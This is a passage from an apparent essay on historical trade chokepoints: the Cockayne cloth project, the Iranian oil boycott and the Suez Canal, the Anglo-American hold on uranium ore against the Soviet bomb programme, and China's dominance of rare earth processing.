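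Some of the Crown's other policies made dyeing harder. Dyers used alum to fix colour to wool, but in October 1614 James I banned imports of it (*A proclamation prohibiting the importation of allome into any His Maiesties dominions*). Dyers then had to rely on the Crown's own alum works in Yorkshire, which were in financial trouble. Logwood, an imported dyewood, was considered a "deceitful" dye, and Posselt's Textile Journal (1914) records a 1615 royal grant that created an office to seize and burn any that reached London.

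Lack of capital did more immediate harm. The plan depended on the old company's rich merchants joining the new one, and most declined. Many of the original subscribers never paid what they had promised. The new company had taken over the main export route for English cloth, but it could not afford to buy the cloth weavers brought to market in 1615, and prices fell. Between Christmas 1614 and late March 1615, exports dropped by 17,211 cloths, more than half of an average quarter's shipments from London in 1614. Most of the drop was in white cloth. In May 1615 the letter-writer John Chamberlain observed that there was no more dyed and dressed cloth about than before.

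England's own trading privileges made it hard to find other buyers. The new company had inherited the Merchant Adventurers' territory, which covered the Low Countries and part of Germany. The chartered rights of the Eastland and Levant companies obstructed merchants who tried to sell in the Baltic or the Mediterranean. Germany was more promising, since Stade had sent envoys early in 1614 to offer a market for finished cloth, but German buyers did not take enough to make up for the Dutch market.

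The losses spread back through the trade, as the theory of derived demand predicts. Clothiers, who organised the weaving, complained that the company would not buy their cloth, and wool growers complained that the clothiers would not buy their wool. London's clothworkers and dyers, whom the scheme was meant to enrich, eventually asked the king to make the Merchant Adventurers employ them, "for relief of their great distress".

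Early in 1616 the company complained that smugglers, and some of its own members, were sending white cloth out through provincial ports. The Privy Council responded by requiring members to export one finished cloth for every nine white ones. The company met its first-year quota of 6,000, but in August and September it was still protesting about the cloth the government ordered it to buy. Bacon suggested making the English wear more cloth and less silk.

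Meanwhile the Dutch were becoming less dependent on English weavers. Their government subsidised new looms, and Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador at The Hague, reported that the province of Holland alone was making 200 cloths a week. That is a rate of about 10,000 a year, equal to roughly 8 percent of London's exports in 1614. Despite the English ban on wool exports, Carleton found that the Dutch were getting enough wool at home, from Germany and Spain, and from English smugglers.

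The dispute hurt the Dutch too. Carleton expected it to reduce many of the craftsmen who finished English cloth to begging, and in September 1616 the States General invited the new company to talks. In October the English government stopped all cloth exports to the Dutch Republic and tried to route sales through Calais. The Dutch broke off the talks in November and forbade English finished cloth even to pass through their territory to other countries. James ordered every member of the old company to join the new one, but they saw that the new company was close to collapse and refused.

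The new company gave up its charter in January 1617. James I made the old company, the Merchant Adventurers, guarantee him £15,000 a year in customs before he restored its privileges by proclamation that August. The Merchant Adventurers agreed to keep exporting one finished cloth for every nine white ones. By October the clothworkers were complaining that the company was not buying the finished cloth it had promised to take.

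### A veto on each side

The Crown could deny Dutch finishers the English white cloth they depended on, and no other country could quickly replace it in such quantities. But withholding the cloth reduced the Crown's customs revenue and deprived English weavers of their living, so James began licensing exceptions almost at once. He did not completely stop exports of it to the Dutch until October 1616, after they had had time to set up looms.

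England did not have the power to direct the finished cloth trade. The king could order white cloth kept from Dutch dyers, but he could not order into existence the skill that English dyers lacked or the capital that the new company lacked. England might have acquired both through years of steady investment, but the States General could still cut off foreign buyers with a single vote. As long as the Dutch received white cloth, refusing finished cloth did them little harm. The English had poor alternatives, since the Archduke accepted only white cloth and other English companies held the rights to more distant markets.

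Before 1614 England also had the power to profit from the growing cloth trade. It collected duty on the trade, and its merchants and weavers made their living from it. The attempt to take the finishers' share put that income at risk. England gained no useful time from the delay, and the Dutch used it to develop a substitute. Bacon had warned that "this feeding of the foreigner may be dangerous". Each side depended on the other's work while trying to learn it, but the Dutch had less to learn because they already had the finishing trades and the buyers.

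### Bad dyeing, Dutch power or a grab for the monopoly

Some historians have doubted that Cockayne ever meant to finish much cloth. Sakai, who largely follows the American historian Joel Benson, thinks the scheme arose mainly because rival trading companies, above all the Eastland Company, were jealous of the Merchant Adventurers. On this view, the promoters wanted the right to export white cloth, and talk of jobs for dyers helped win over the king and Parliament. The Eastland Company's failed request of 1602 supports this view, as does the 1615 charter. The charter let the new company export 30,000 white cloths a year and required only 6,000 finished ones in the first year, although that quota was to triple by the third.

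But Cockayne had also represented the Eastland Company in 1606, when it backed a bill to promote the export of finished cloth, and he had a real business reason for wanting more of it exported. The licence for white cloth could also have an innocent explanation, since a company still training its dyers needed something to sell. He could easily have had both motives, and the evidence does not show which mattered more to him.

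Motive helps to explain why the new company was so weak, but not why finished cloth failed to sell. The scheme expelled the Merchant Adventurers from their own trade, so it was unlikely to get their money or contacts.

The Merchant Adventurers blamed bad dyeing. They had an interest in saying so, but Throckmorton gave a similar warning, and the new company's unsold stock supported their claim. Some English dyed cloth did sell abroad. In the 1590s the London merchant John Quarles specialised in dyed and dressed cloth from Reading and Kent, which his agent sold at Stade. The agent thought he could sell 500 cloths a year. That was enough for a merchant to make a living, but Cockayne's promoters had promised the king a hundred times as many.

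Cockayne therefore needed the Dutch market to sell cloth on the scale he promised, but he also needed better dyeing, because English buyers did not want the cloth. The ban may have mattered most because it took away customers the new industry needed while it learned. It also suggests that the Dutch finishers took English competition seriously, since they would have had little reason to keep out cloth that nobody would ever buy.

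Historians also disagree about how long the damage lasted. The Danish historian Astrid Friis, whose *Alderman Cockayne's Project and the Cloth Trade* (1927) is the classic study, held that the failure was disruptive enough to bring on a depression by 1620. Benson thought the harm was brief. In 1618 London exported 102,000 unfinished cloths, of which the Merchant Adventurers shipped 68,000. The London total was about a fifth below that of 1614 but slightly above that of 1600, and it excludes finished cloth. Benson blamed the later slump on debased coinage in Germany and Poland, which made English goods more expensive there. Barry Supple had also stressed foreign currency manipulation in *Commercial Crisis and Change in England* (1959).

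The recovery by 1618 makes it hard to blame Cockayne for the whole depression, but export totals do not show how much weaving the Dutch kept. Durham thought that the Dutch had made a permanent gain, and that England might not have held its own if war had not soon distracted the Dutch. In 1622 a Privy Council committee investigating the slump listed the growth of cloth-making abroad as the first cause, and attributed that growth chiefly to wool exported from England, Scotland and Ireland.

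## Iranian oil, 1951 to 1954, and the Suez Canal, 1956

On 1 May 1951 the Shah of Iran signed a law nationalising the country's oil industry, which until then had belonged to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, a British firm that became British Petroleum (BP) in 1954. Mohammad Mossadegh, the new prime minister and leader of a nationalist coalition called the National Front, had pushed for the law. Iran was the world's fourth-largest oil producer. *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq* (Brew, 2024) reports that Iran exported more than 600,000 barrels a day in early 1951, or about 30 million tons a year. Its exports had stopped by the end of the year.

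England already had the weavers when James I tried to gain the finishing trades. In Iran, foreigners ran the wells and every later stage of the oil trade, and Mossadegh set out to take over the operations on Iranian soil.

Iranians had good reason to think they were getting little for their oil. According to the published figures in Painter and Brew's *The Oil Issue in Iran*, from 1933 to 1948 the company made £115 million in net profit, the British government collected £118 million in tax from it, and Iran received £69 million, or 23 percent of the total. But Mossadegh's main concern was political rather than financial. The company had bribed members of parliament and newspaper editors, and Kanwar's *States, Firms, and Oil* (2000) quotes his memoirs on the aim of "getting rid of the domination of a great world power".

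### Wells without ships

Iran took the oilfields of Khuzestan, in the south-west, and the refinery at Abadan, the largest in the world, but it did not get Anglo-Iranian's tankers and had no tanker fleet of its own. According to BP's history of its shipping business, Anglo-Iranian owned more than 150 tankers and had more than 300 counting those it chartered.

Hiring a tanker was difficult because seven large companies, five of them American, dominated the oil trade outside the United States. Officials wrote in a US government paper, now in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian, that the seven controlled "world tanker transportation facilities". That was probably an exaggeration. According to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *Owned and Chartered Oil and Gas Tankers*, the big companies chartered 39 percent of the world's tanker tonnage in 1938 and 58 percent in 1960. If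 the share rose steadily, they chartered about half the fleet in 1951, in addition to the tankers they owned. Independent owners had the rest, but many of them depended on charters from the same companies. The Soviet Union, a possible customer for Iranian oil, had only 28 tankers.

The seven companies were also the main buyers. In 1952 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the seven controlled most of the refining and marketing outside the United States. Much of the world's oil never reached an open market, because it went from a company's own wells to its own refineries or to another large company under a long contract. *Squabbling Sisters* (Madureira 2017) lists two such contracts, in which Anglo-Iranian agreed to sell 291,500 barrels a day to Jersey Standard (later Exxon) and 73,000 to Socony (later Mobil). Together these equalled about 60 percent of Iran's exports. Anglo-Iranian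 also had access to oil in Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar, so it could try to keep these customers after it lost its Iranian wells.

Iran also relied on British technicians to run its oil industry and kept hard currency in British banks. In *Iran's Position in the East-West Conflict*, an estimate from early 1951, American intelligence officers judged that Iran depended on the West for "markets, money, equipment, and technical advice". They doubted that Iran would force the company out, partly because of the economic and technical problems this would cause.

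### The boycott

The company withdrew its tankers first. In June 1951 the Iranian authorities told Eric Drake, its general manager in Iran, to issue receipts to tanker captains stating that their cargoes came from the new National Iranian Oil Company. Drake refused, and the company redeployed the fleet over about two weeks. It also moved its tugs and barges from Abadan to Iraq and Kuwait. Exports had fallen to zero by September, as Brew (2019) recounts in *The Collapse Narrative*.

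In August the British government banned exports of sugar, steel and other important goods to Iran and blocked the country's hard-currency accounts in British banks. It also began bringing British staff home. The last of them left in October, after Iranian troops took over the refinery, according to Informed Comment (2024). The Iranians had expected to hire technicians elsewhere and then train their own people. But the United States, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, Pakistan and West Germany refused to provide them, and only Italy agreed.

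Meanwhile the companies pumped more oil in Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar. Anglo-Iranian lost 15 million tons of Iranian crude, but Kanwar found that its sales fell by only 2 million tons, from 38.5 million. Refined products were harder to replace than crude. Abadan had made 40 percent of the aviation fuel produced in friendly foreign countries, and the United States was fighting a war in Korea. Anglo-Iranian ran its Scottish and Welsh refineries above normal capacity and bought products in the United States, but its new refinery at Aden did not start operating until 1954. The American government let the oil companies plan supplies together, which competition law normally forbade. By early 1952 the oil market had recovered.

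Anglo-Iranian and its allies then had to stop anyone else from buying Iranian oil. They threatened to sue buyers for handling stolen goods, and Anglo-Iranian went to court in Aden, Italy and Japan. The American government asked the smaller American oil companies not to buy. In July 1952 the Royal Navy frightened off other shipowners by intercepting the tanker *Rose Mary*, which was carrying Iranian oil, and forcing it into Aden, a British protectorate.

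Hungary and Poland wanted to buy half a million tons at a reduced price, but Kanwar judges that the companies' control of tankers proved decisive. Some oil reached Japan, where Anglo-Iranian went to the Tokyo Court of Appeal to prevent its sale. During the whole dispute Iran sold only 132,000 tons, less than two days' exports at the rate of early 1951. Because so little of the oil was taken away, Iranian staff never had the chance to show how much they could produce, so it is hard to tell how much the shortage of technicians mattered.

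### What the CIA expected

CIA analysts had expected Iran to do much better. In a paper dated 22 August 1951, they predicted that even without help from other governments, Iran could probably find enough technicians, tankers and customers within a year to sell 3 to 4 million tons annually, about 12 to 15 percent of the previous rate. They thought Iran had enough gold and foreign exchange to get through a year or longer with the industry idle.

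The analysts did not think that such a small trade would ruin Iran, because Iranians had been receiving only £20 to £30 of every £100 of oil sold, and foreigners had taken the rest. After nationalisation, sales might bring in only £10 to £15 for every £100 before, but Iran would no longer have to share the money with the company or the British Treasury. The country as a whole would be slightly worse off, with less foreign exchange and a lower national income, but the government's net revenue would be higher than before.

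This was optimistic even if its assumptions held. The government would have to pay to run an industry built to handle about seven times as much oil, and customers who risked a lawsuit would expect a discount.

The sales forecast was much too high. Over two years, Iran sold about 4 percent of what the analysts had thought it could sell in one. They had warned that economics alone would not decide the matter, but the dangers they described were mostly inside Iran, such as unemployment, inflation and communist agitation. They did not discuss lawsuits against buyers or warships stopping cargoes. The British government and the oil companies were trying to make sure that Iran could not get tankers or technicians at any price it could afford, but the analysts had in effect treated these like the zinc in Hicks's formula, as available to anyone who offered enough money.

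The forecast may have been premature rather than wrong. Early in 1953 the CIA again concluded that Iran could sell millions of tons a year by using tankers outside the big companies' control and offering steep discounts. Brew gives the range as 3 to 7 million tons, while *The Collapse Narrative* gives a maximum of 3.7 million. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, considered it an "inescapable fact" that Iran would soon start defying the embargo. But officials at the Petroleum Administration for Defense, the American agency that monitored world oil supplies, saw no market for Iranian oil and thought Iran would need two years to win back its share. Mossadegh fell before anyone could find out who was right. The boycott worked almost completely for two years, but how much longer it could have lasted is uncertain.

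### Living without oil

Mossadegh could also weaken the boycott's effect by making Iran less dependent on oil revenue. Oil had supplied an estimated 25 to 40 percent of the government's income and 60 to 75 percent of the country's foreign exchange. But the industry employed only about 50,000 people and had few links with other businesses, while agriculture made up 80 percent of the economy.

In July 1952 Mossadegh briefly left office and returned after mass demonstrations. His government began to plan for an economy without oil. Imports fell sharply and non-oil exports grew. To cover the budget deficit, the government issued 2 billion rials between July 1952 and January 1953, which increased the currency in circulation by 20 percent. Two successive good harvests reduced the need for imports and kept rural people at work.

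In *The Collapse Narrative*, Brew argues that this economy might have succeeded if Mossadegh had been able to keep the country politically stable. Kanwar cites the economists Patrick Clawson and Cyrus Sassanpour, who concluded that by 1952–53 Iran could sustain both its budget and its balance of payments without oil. But Kamran Dadkhah described an economy suffering from recession, inflation and shortages, and M. G. Majd considered much of the data behind the optimistic view unreliable.

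The best evidence for Brew's argument comes from American diplomats, who disliked Mossadegh's policies and had no reason to overstate their success. They expected the printing of money to cause serious inflation, but in late 1952 the cost of living was still fairly stable. As late as August 1953, the month of the coup, the embassy thought the government could "avert an acute financial crisis for an indeterminate period". This supports the view that Iran could have kept going for some time, but it is weaker evidence that Iran could have prospered, since the government had counted on oil revenue to pay for its development plan.

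Mossadegh could more easily refuse an unfavourable settlement because Iran could manage without oil income. In the winter of 1952–53 the American government offered $100 million if he would accept a deal under which the big companies restarted Iran's exports. He wanted the money and was willing to sell to foreign companies, but he objected to terms that would have denied Iran control over the price of its oil and how much it exported.

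The talks finally failed over compensation. Mossadegh would pay only for the company's physical property, worth about $30 million. The British also wanted the profits the company would have earned over the remaining four decades of its concession, and estimates of the total exceeded $1 billion. Brew explains that the British feared a small payment would encourage other countries to nationalise. They could also wait, because Anglo-Iranian had already replaced most of its lost oil. The boycott had hurt Iran far more, but Mossadegh still refused Britain's terms.

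### The coup and the consortium

In August 1953 a coup supported by Britain and the United States overthrew Mossadegh. Historians disagree about whether the Americans acted mainly because of oil or communism. In *The Collapse Narrative*, Brew argues that the Americans feared Iran would disintegrate without oil revenue and drift towards communism, although they had little evidence that a collapse was near. If so, the boycott contributed to Mossadegh's fall by alarming the Americans rather than by exhausting Iran's resources. Kanwar gives more weight to the economic damage inside Iran, because it added to the discontent that Mossadegh's opponents exploited.

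The settlement of October 1954 put a consortium of foreign companies in charge of Iranian oil. Anglo-Iranian held 40 percent, five American companies together held another 40 percent, and Royal Dutch Shell and the Compagnie Française des Pétroles shared the remaining 20 percent. Iran still legally owned the industry, but the companies controlled the flow of oil for the next 20 years.

Iran now received half the consortium's profits, up from 23 percent. But Saudi Arabia had obtained an equal split from its American companies in December 1950 without nationalising anything, and Anglo-Iranian had offered Iran equal shares before the nationalisation, though the Iranian government did not make the offer public. Taking over the wells therefore probably gained Iran little money, especially given more than three years of lost exports.

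Anglo-Iranian had kept Iranian oil off the market by withholding tankers and customers, but it could not force a return to sole control of the fields. The American government believed that Iranians would react violently if the company came back alone. It also needed the other big companies to make room for Iranian oil in an oversupplied market, and it had to press the American firms to take part. The consortium brought the oil back gradually to avoid a sharp fall in prices.

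On 5 October 1954 the tanker *British Advocate* arrived to load the first oil products at Abadan in three years. Iran asked for help in starting its own tanker fleet. Shell and the British Tanker Company, Anglo-Iranian's shipping arm, had to charter two new ships and train Iranian cadets.

### The pilots at Suez

In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, ostensibly to pay for a dam with the tolls. The canal runs more than 100 miles between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea. According to BP, two-thirds of western Europe's oil imports came from the Middle East, and two-thirds of that oil came through the canal, so the canal carried about 44 percent of western Europe's imported oil.

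Egypt needed pilots to keep the canal open. These are experienced sailors who board each ship and guide it through the narrow channel. The former canal company had about 200, most of them foreigners. Most of the foreign pilots left in September, much as the British technicians had left Abadan five years earlier. Traffic continued, with the remaining pilots working longer hours while Egypt recruited and trained others.

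Pilots were easier to replace than tankers, partly because Egypt needed only a couple of hundred people to run the canal, while Iran would have needed a large fleet to export its oil at the old rate. Egypt could also recruit from outside the former company, because ports around the world employ pilots, and a sailor who already knows how to handle large ships in confined waters can learn a new channel in weeks. Nobody could keep experienced seamen away from Egypt the way seven companies could keep most of the world's tankers away from Iran.

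Shipowners brought their own ships and cargoes to the Suez Canal, so Nasser did not have to find transport or buyers. They also wanted the canal to stay open, because the usual alternative was the long voyage around Africa. Buyers of Iranian oil had a much better alternative in Kuwait, at the head of the same gulf. A boycott of Iran therefore cost the large oil companies little and discouraged other governments from nationalising their oil, whereas avoiding the canal would have raised the companies' shipping costs on every voyage.

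War stopped the traffic through the canal. Israel invaded Egypt in October, and Britain and France followed two days later, saying they wanted to protect passage through the canal. Egypt responded by sinking 40 ships to block it. On one day in November, BP had eight tankers sailing home around the Cape of Good Hope and 47 sailing empty around it to load in the East. Another 56 were heading west to look for oil, but the United States released very little. The American government, furious about the invasion, also blocked loans that Britain needed from the International Monetary Fund. Britain halted the operation on 7 November and withdrew its troops.

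The canal reopened a few months later, and the Egyptians ran it efficiently, to the surprise of the shipping industry. Egypt could now operate the canal as well as close it, and it collected the tolls. Its hold on the oil trade was less secure. In 1956 BP and Shell forecast that oil shipments from the Middle East to north-west Europe would reach 400 million tons by 1970, while even the most optimistic estimate of the canal's capacity in 1970 was 260 million. The oil companies were already looking for other routes.

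## The Anglo-American hold on uranium ore, 1944 to 1949

James I and Mossadegh each tried to run a trade when others controlled its other stages. The American and British governments began buying up uranium ore in 1944 because they wanted it for an atomic bomb and hoped to keep everyone else, above all the Soviet Union, from getting enough to build one.

Every bomb project of the time started with uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Engineers can separate it from the rest, a process called enrichment. They can instead load natural uranium into a reactor, where some of the much more common uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

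Before the war, miners had dug uranium ore mostly for its radium, and hardly anyone had prospected for uranium. *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, by Zeman, lists three known sources in 1943, in the Belgian Congo, Canada, and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which Germany then held. The Congolese and Canadian mines typically yielded a ton of uranium from 50 to 100 tons of ore, though the best ore was more than half uranium. Jáchymov had produced only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year. Physicists in several countries were already studying how to split the uranium atom, and for a government, buying two or three mines looked more feasible than hiring all those physicists.

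### The Combined Development Trust

Leslie Groves, the American general in charge of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, first had to find out where the ore was. *Combined Development Trust* (2014), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a secret survey whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired, to buy as much of the supply as it could. To keep Congress from finding out, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, from which he paid for the survey and the ore.

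The Congo was the most important source of ore. Edgar Sengier, head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, had sent more than 1,250 tons of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island in the autumn of 1940, according to the blog Isegoria. To secure future output, the two governments turned to the Belgian state. On 26 September 1944, Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, sent them a memorandum of agreement under which Union Minière would sell the Trust ore containing 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide, or about 1,560 metric tons. The mine needed reopening, and the buyers promised to help the company get the materials for it.

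For the life of that contract and ten years after it, the United States and Britain had first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and on its thorium, which can also yield bomb material. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but could not use any for energy without American and British consent. If the two governments used Congolese ore for commercial power, they would let Belgium take part on "equitable terms". All three governments kept the agreement secret. In 1945 Brazil and the Netherlands also agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

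Britain was joint owner of the Trust, which bought the ore, but got little from its share during the war. Only the United States had the plants to turn the ore into bombs. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee, the Anglo-American body to which the Trust reported, allocated all the Trust's wartime uranium to the United States for weapons. British members pointed out that this left Britain with no reserve, as they later recalled in their *Memorandum on Allocation*.

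### The letter of 3 December 1945

Four months after Hiroshima, Groves wrote to the committee's chairman, Secretary of War Robert Patterson, to report how much of the world's uranium the Trust's "group of nations" controlled. He divided the supply by how soon anyone could mine it:

| Supply | Trust's group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits suitable for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
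| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost is no object | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Russia, Argentina) |

Groves claimed the 97 percent only for output, at a time when few countries had looked for uranium, though people often repeat it as a share of all the world's ore. On his figures, the hold was weaker over longer periods and when cost mattered less. He called the numbers rough and said complete control was impossible. He also told the committee about a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, according to State Department records.

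Groves considered Soviet ore far inferior and thought the Soviet Union probably could not exploit it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He put the practicable minimum stock for a bomb project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. He did not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany in his letter.

In 1946 one American analyst explained that a bomb programme could use poor ore, because mining the ore and extracting the uranium made up so small a fraction of the cost of a bomb that, within wide limits, the ore's richness hardly mattered. Radium producers had needed rich deposits to make a profit. Miners commonly worked gold ore with a fifth of an ounce of gold per ton, and vast quantities of granite contained between a fifth of an ounce and an ounce of uranium per ton. At an ounce per ton, Groves's 100 tons would take more than 3 million tons of granite. A government might attempt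 that if it had nothing better, though no business would. The analyst also found it hardly conceivable that a country as large as the Soviet Union had no deposits easier to work than granite.

### What the Soviet Union already had

The Soviet Union had, or could build, most of the other things a bomb required. The historian David Holloway, in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2018), stresses that it had a strong community of physicists before the war. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Spies supplied British and American reports on how to make a bomb, as well as some of the Trust's secrets. One Soviet agent, Donald Maclean, worked at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948.

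After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash programme and told its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. Around half of them were prospecting for or mining uranium, including about 200,000 in eastern Europe.

Uranium ore was the Soviet Union's weak point. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, describes the known Soviet deposits as poor and scattered, most of them in Central Asia. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. Late in 1944 the secret police, the NKVD, took over the mines and put prisoners from its labour camps to work in them. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, drew on Soviet documents and found much lower averages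 of 0.07 percent in Central Asia and 0.05 percent at two Ukrainian mines in 1946. That year the Central Asian mines produced 18,000 tons of ore, which yielded 7 tons of uranium.

### From seven tons to a bomb

In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had only 7 tons of uranium oxide. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that the first experimental reactor would take 46 tons of uranium and the first reactor for making plutonium another 150.

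Uranium found in Germany made up the shortfall. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May and learned from a factory's records that a trading firm had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. After a night's interrogation, one of the firm's managers gave the location as Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists searched nine of the ten without success, then found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery in the last.

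Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tons at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in a factory that American aircraft had bombed. Kurchatov put the total taken from Germany at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds, and Oleynikov concludes that this was enough to start both reactors. According to Ichikawa, the uranium that Kikoin found came from Congolese ore, which had gone to Germany after the Nazis occupied Belgium. Groves had tried to prevent such finds. Holloway reports that Groves ordered the bombing of the German uranium plant, and that American troops removed 1,000 tons of oxide from an area due to pass to the Soviet Union.

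The Red Army had meanwhile occupied Jáchymov. On 23 November 1945, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, Czechoslovakia secretly agreed to sell its uranium only to the Soviet Union. The treaty resembled the Belgian one, and Zeman thinks Soviet officials may have copied it, since their spies kept them well informed about the Manhattan Project. Jáchymov had 7,966 workers in 1948, of whom 3,563 were German prisoners of war, and convicts began working there in 1949. Czechoslovakia sent the Soviet Union 14.5 tons of uranium in 1946 and 84 tons in 1949.

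Much larger deposits lay across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where miners had dug silver for centuries. Soviet geologists learned how large these deposits were only in 1946, and a Soviet state company, Wismut, took over the mining in 1947. The NKVD general who ran it had commanded labour camps, and at first he cut the food rations of miners who missed their quotas. Troops closed off the mining districts. The ore contained about 0.15 percent uranium in 1948, poor by Congolese standards but twice as rich as the Central Asian ore. At least 20,000 Wismut miners eventually suffered or died from lung disease caused by radiation and dust.

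In 1946 the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tons of uranium, measured as metal, including 62 tons from abroad. Ichikawa finds that by 1949, with new mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, it could reliably supply its reactors and enrichment plant. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb.

### How much time the ore bought

The Soviet test surprised Washington. In October 1946 American intelligence analysts had predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over the next three years they leaned towards the later date. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told President Truman in July 1948 that mid-1950 was the earliest date remotely possible and mid-1953 the most probable. British intelligence, basing its estimate mainly on the shortage of uranium, forecast January 1951. The National Security Archive notes that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before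 Truman announced the test.

The analysts were so confident that the Soviet Union was short of ore that they dismissed better evidence. From late 1946 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. But the analysts thought the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, so they decided that a programme of that size was impossible. Their reserve figures came from pre-war geological surveys, made when hardly anyone wanted uranium.

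Groves's own forecast was much longer, at 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, shows that he based it on his low opinion of Soviet industry, so the forecast is weak evidence about ore. A DuPont official had told him that Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death", and a Union Carbide executive thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build an enrichment plant without American knowledge.

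The best evidence of how the uranium shortage affected the Soviet programme comes from Khariton, who later reported Kurchatov's belief that the uranium from Germany had saved a year. This is an insider's estimate of the delay the Soviet Union avoided, and nobody has an equally direct figure for the delay it suffered. Mellor thinks that the lack of uranium stalled the programme in the first few years after the war.

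The dates suggest that any large delay came early. The first American reactor started in December 1942 and the first Soviet one in December 1946, and each country tested its first bomb about two years and eight months after its reactor started. If a shortage of ore delayed Kurchatov after 1946, other advantages, such as stolen designs, must have made up for it. Before then he was certainly short of uranium, but until August 1945 he was also short of staff, equipment and political priority. The Soviet government had barely looked for ore because it did not yet urgently want a bomb.

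Other causes of delay came later. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway 2004) mentions problems in starting up both the plutonium reactor and the enrichment plant, and the website Weapons and Warfare says the reactor's problems delayed the test by 18 months. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment. Because the Soviet Union was building mines, metal works and reactors all at once, more ore would have helped only if the next stage was ready for it. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the ore shortage from other causes of delay, and the same difficulty arises in judging how far American controls on AI chips have set back Chinese developers.

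The Trust caused only part of the Soviet shortage. The Soviet Union would have been short of uranium in 1945 even if Groves had bought nothing, and Belgium, an ally of the United States and Britain, might have refused to sell to Stalin anyway. The Trust let the United States and Britain rely on that refusal, but the Soviet Union got its ore from places the Trust had never controlled.

Relying on poor ore was expensive for the Soviet Union. In the first quarter of 1946 its Central Asian mining combine received 12 million roubles, more than the plutonium complex (10 million) or the main enrichment complex (5 million). Ore was therefore a large part of a bomb's cost for a country without Congolese ore, though a small part for a country that had it. Groves had treated the cost of Soviet ore as a barrier, but Stalin was willing to pay it. Marshall's rule about small shares did not protect the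 Trust, because Stalin would not give up the bomb and could replace rich ore with poor ore and far more labour.

The shortage may have limited the number of Soviet bombs for longer than it delayed the first one. By July 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union had accumulated at least 1,325 tons of uranium oxide, according to a State Department note on their estimate. By then they expected other problems, such as a lack of heavy water for reactors, to delay the first bomb, but they still based their forecast of the Soviet arsenal in 1957 on the supply of uranium. Uranium remained scarce in the Soviet Union until geologists using airborne radiation detectors found large deposits in Central Asia during the 1950s. But the analysts had also expected the Saxon mines to run out within about a year, whereas Wismut kept mining until 1990 and produced 230,400 metric tons of uranium in all.

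## Rare earths: mines outside China, processing inside it

The Combined Development Trust tried to hold a rival back by buying up ore. In the rare earth trade, the United States has one of the world's largest mines, but China has most of the plants that process the ore.

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Most of their commercial value comes from permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without an electric current and are used in car motors, wind turbines, missiles and data-centre disk drives. Two "light" rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, give the most common type of these magnets its strength. Small amounts of two "heavy" rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, keep these magnets working at high temperatures.

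### From ore to magnet

Miners crush the ore and concentrate the minerals that contain rare earths. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and removes unwanted material, which often includes radioactive thorium, leaving a mixture of rare earths. Separating the mixture is the hardest part, because the elements are chemically similar. Refiners mix the solution with an organic solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeat this through a long series of tanks until each element comes out as a pure oxide. Other plants turn the oxides into metal, cast the metal into alloys, grind these to powder, and press and bake it into magnets.

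China's share of world output rises after the mine. The IEA's *Rare earth elements*, a 2026 study by the International Energy Agency, gives these figures for the four magnet metals:

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of demand outside China and Myanmar that existing plants there can meet | Possible output outside China and Myanmar in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 45% | just over 50,000 tonnes |
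| Refining | 91% | 20% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | 94% | 14% | 18,000 tonnes |

The last column includes announced projects, some of which will open late or never. In 2025 China's share of refining fell to 85 percent, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), and its share of mining was 59 percent, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026).

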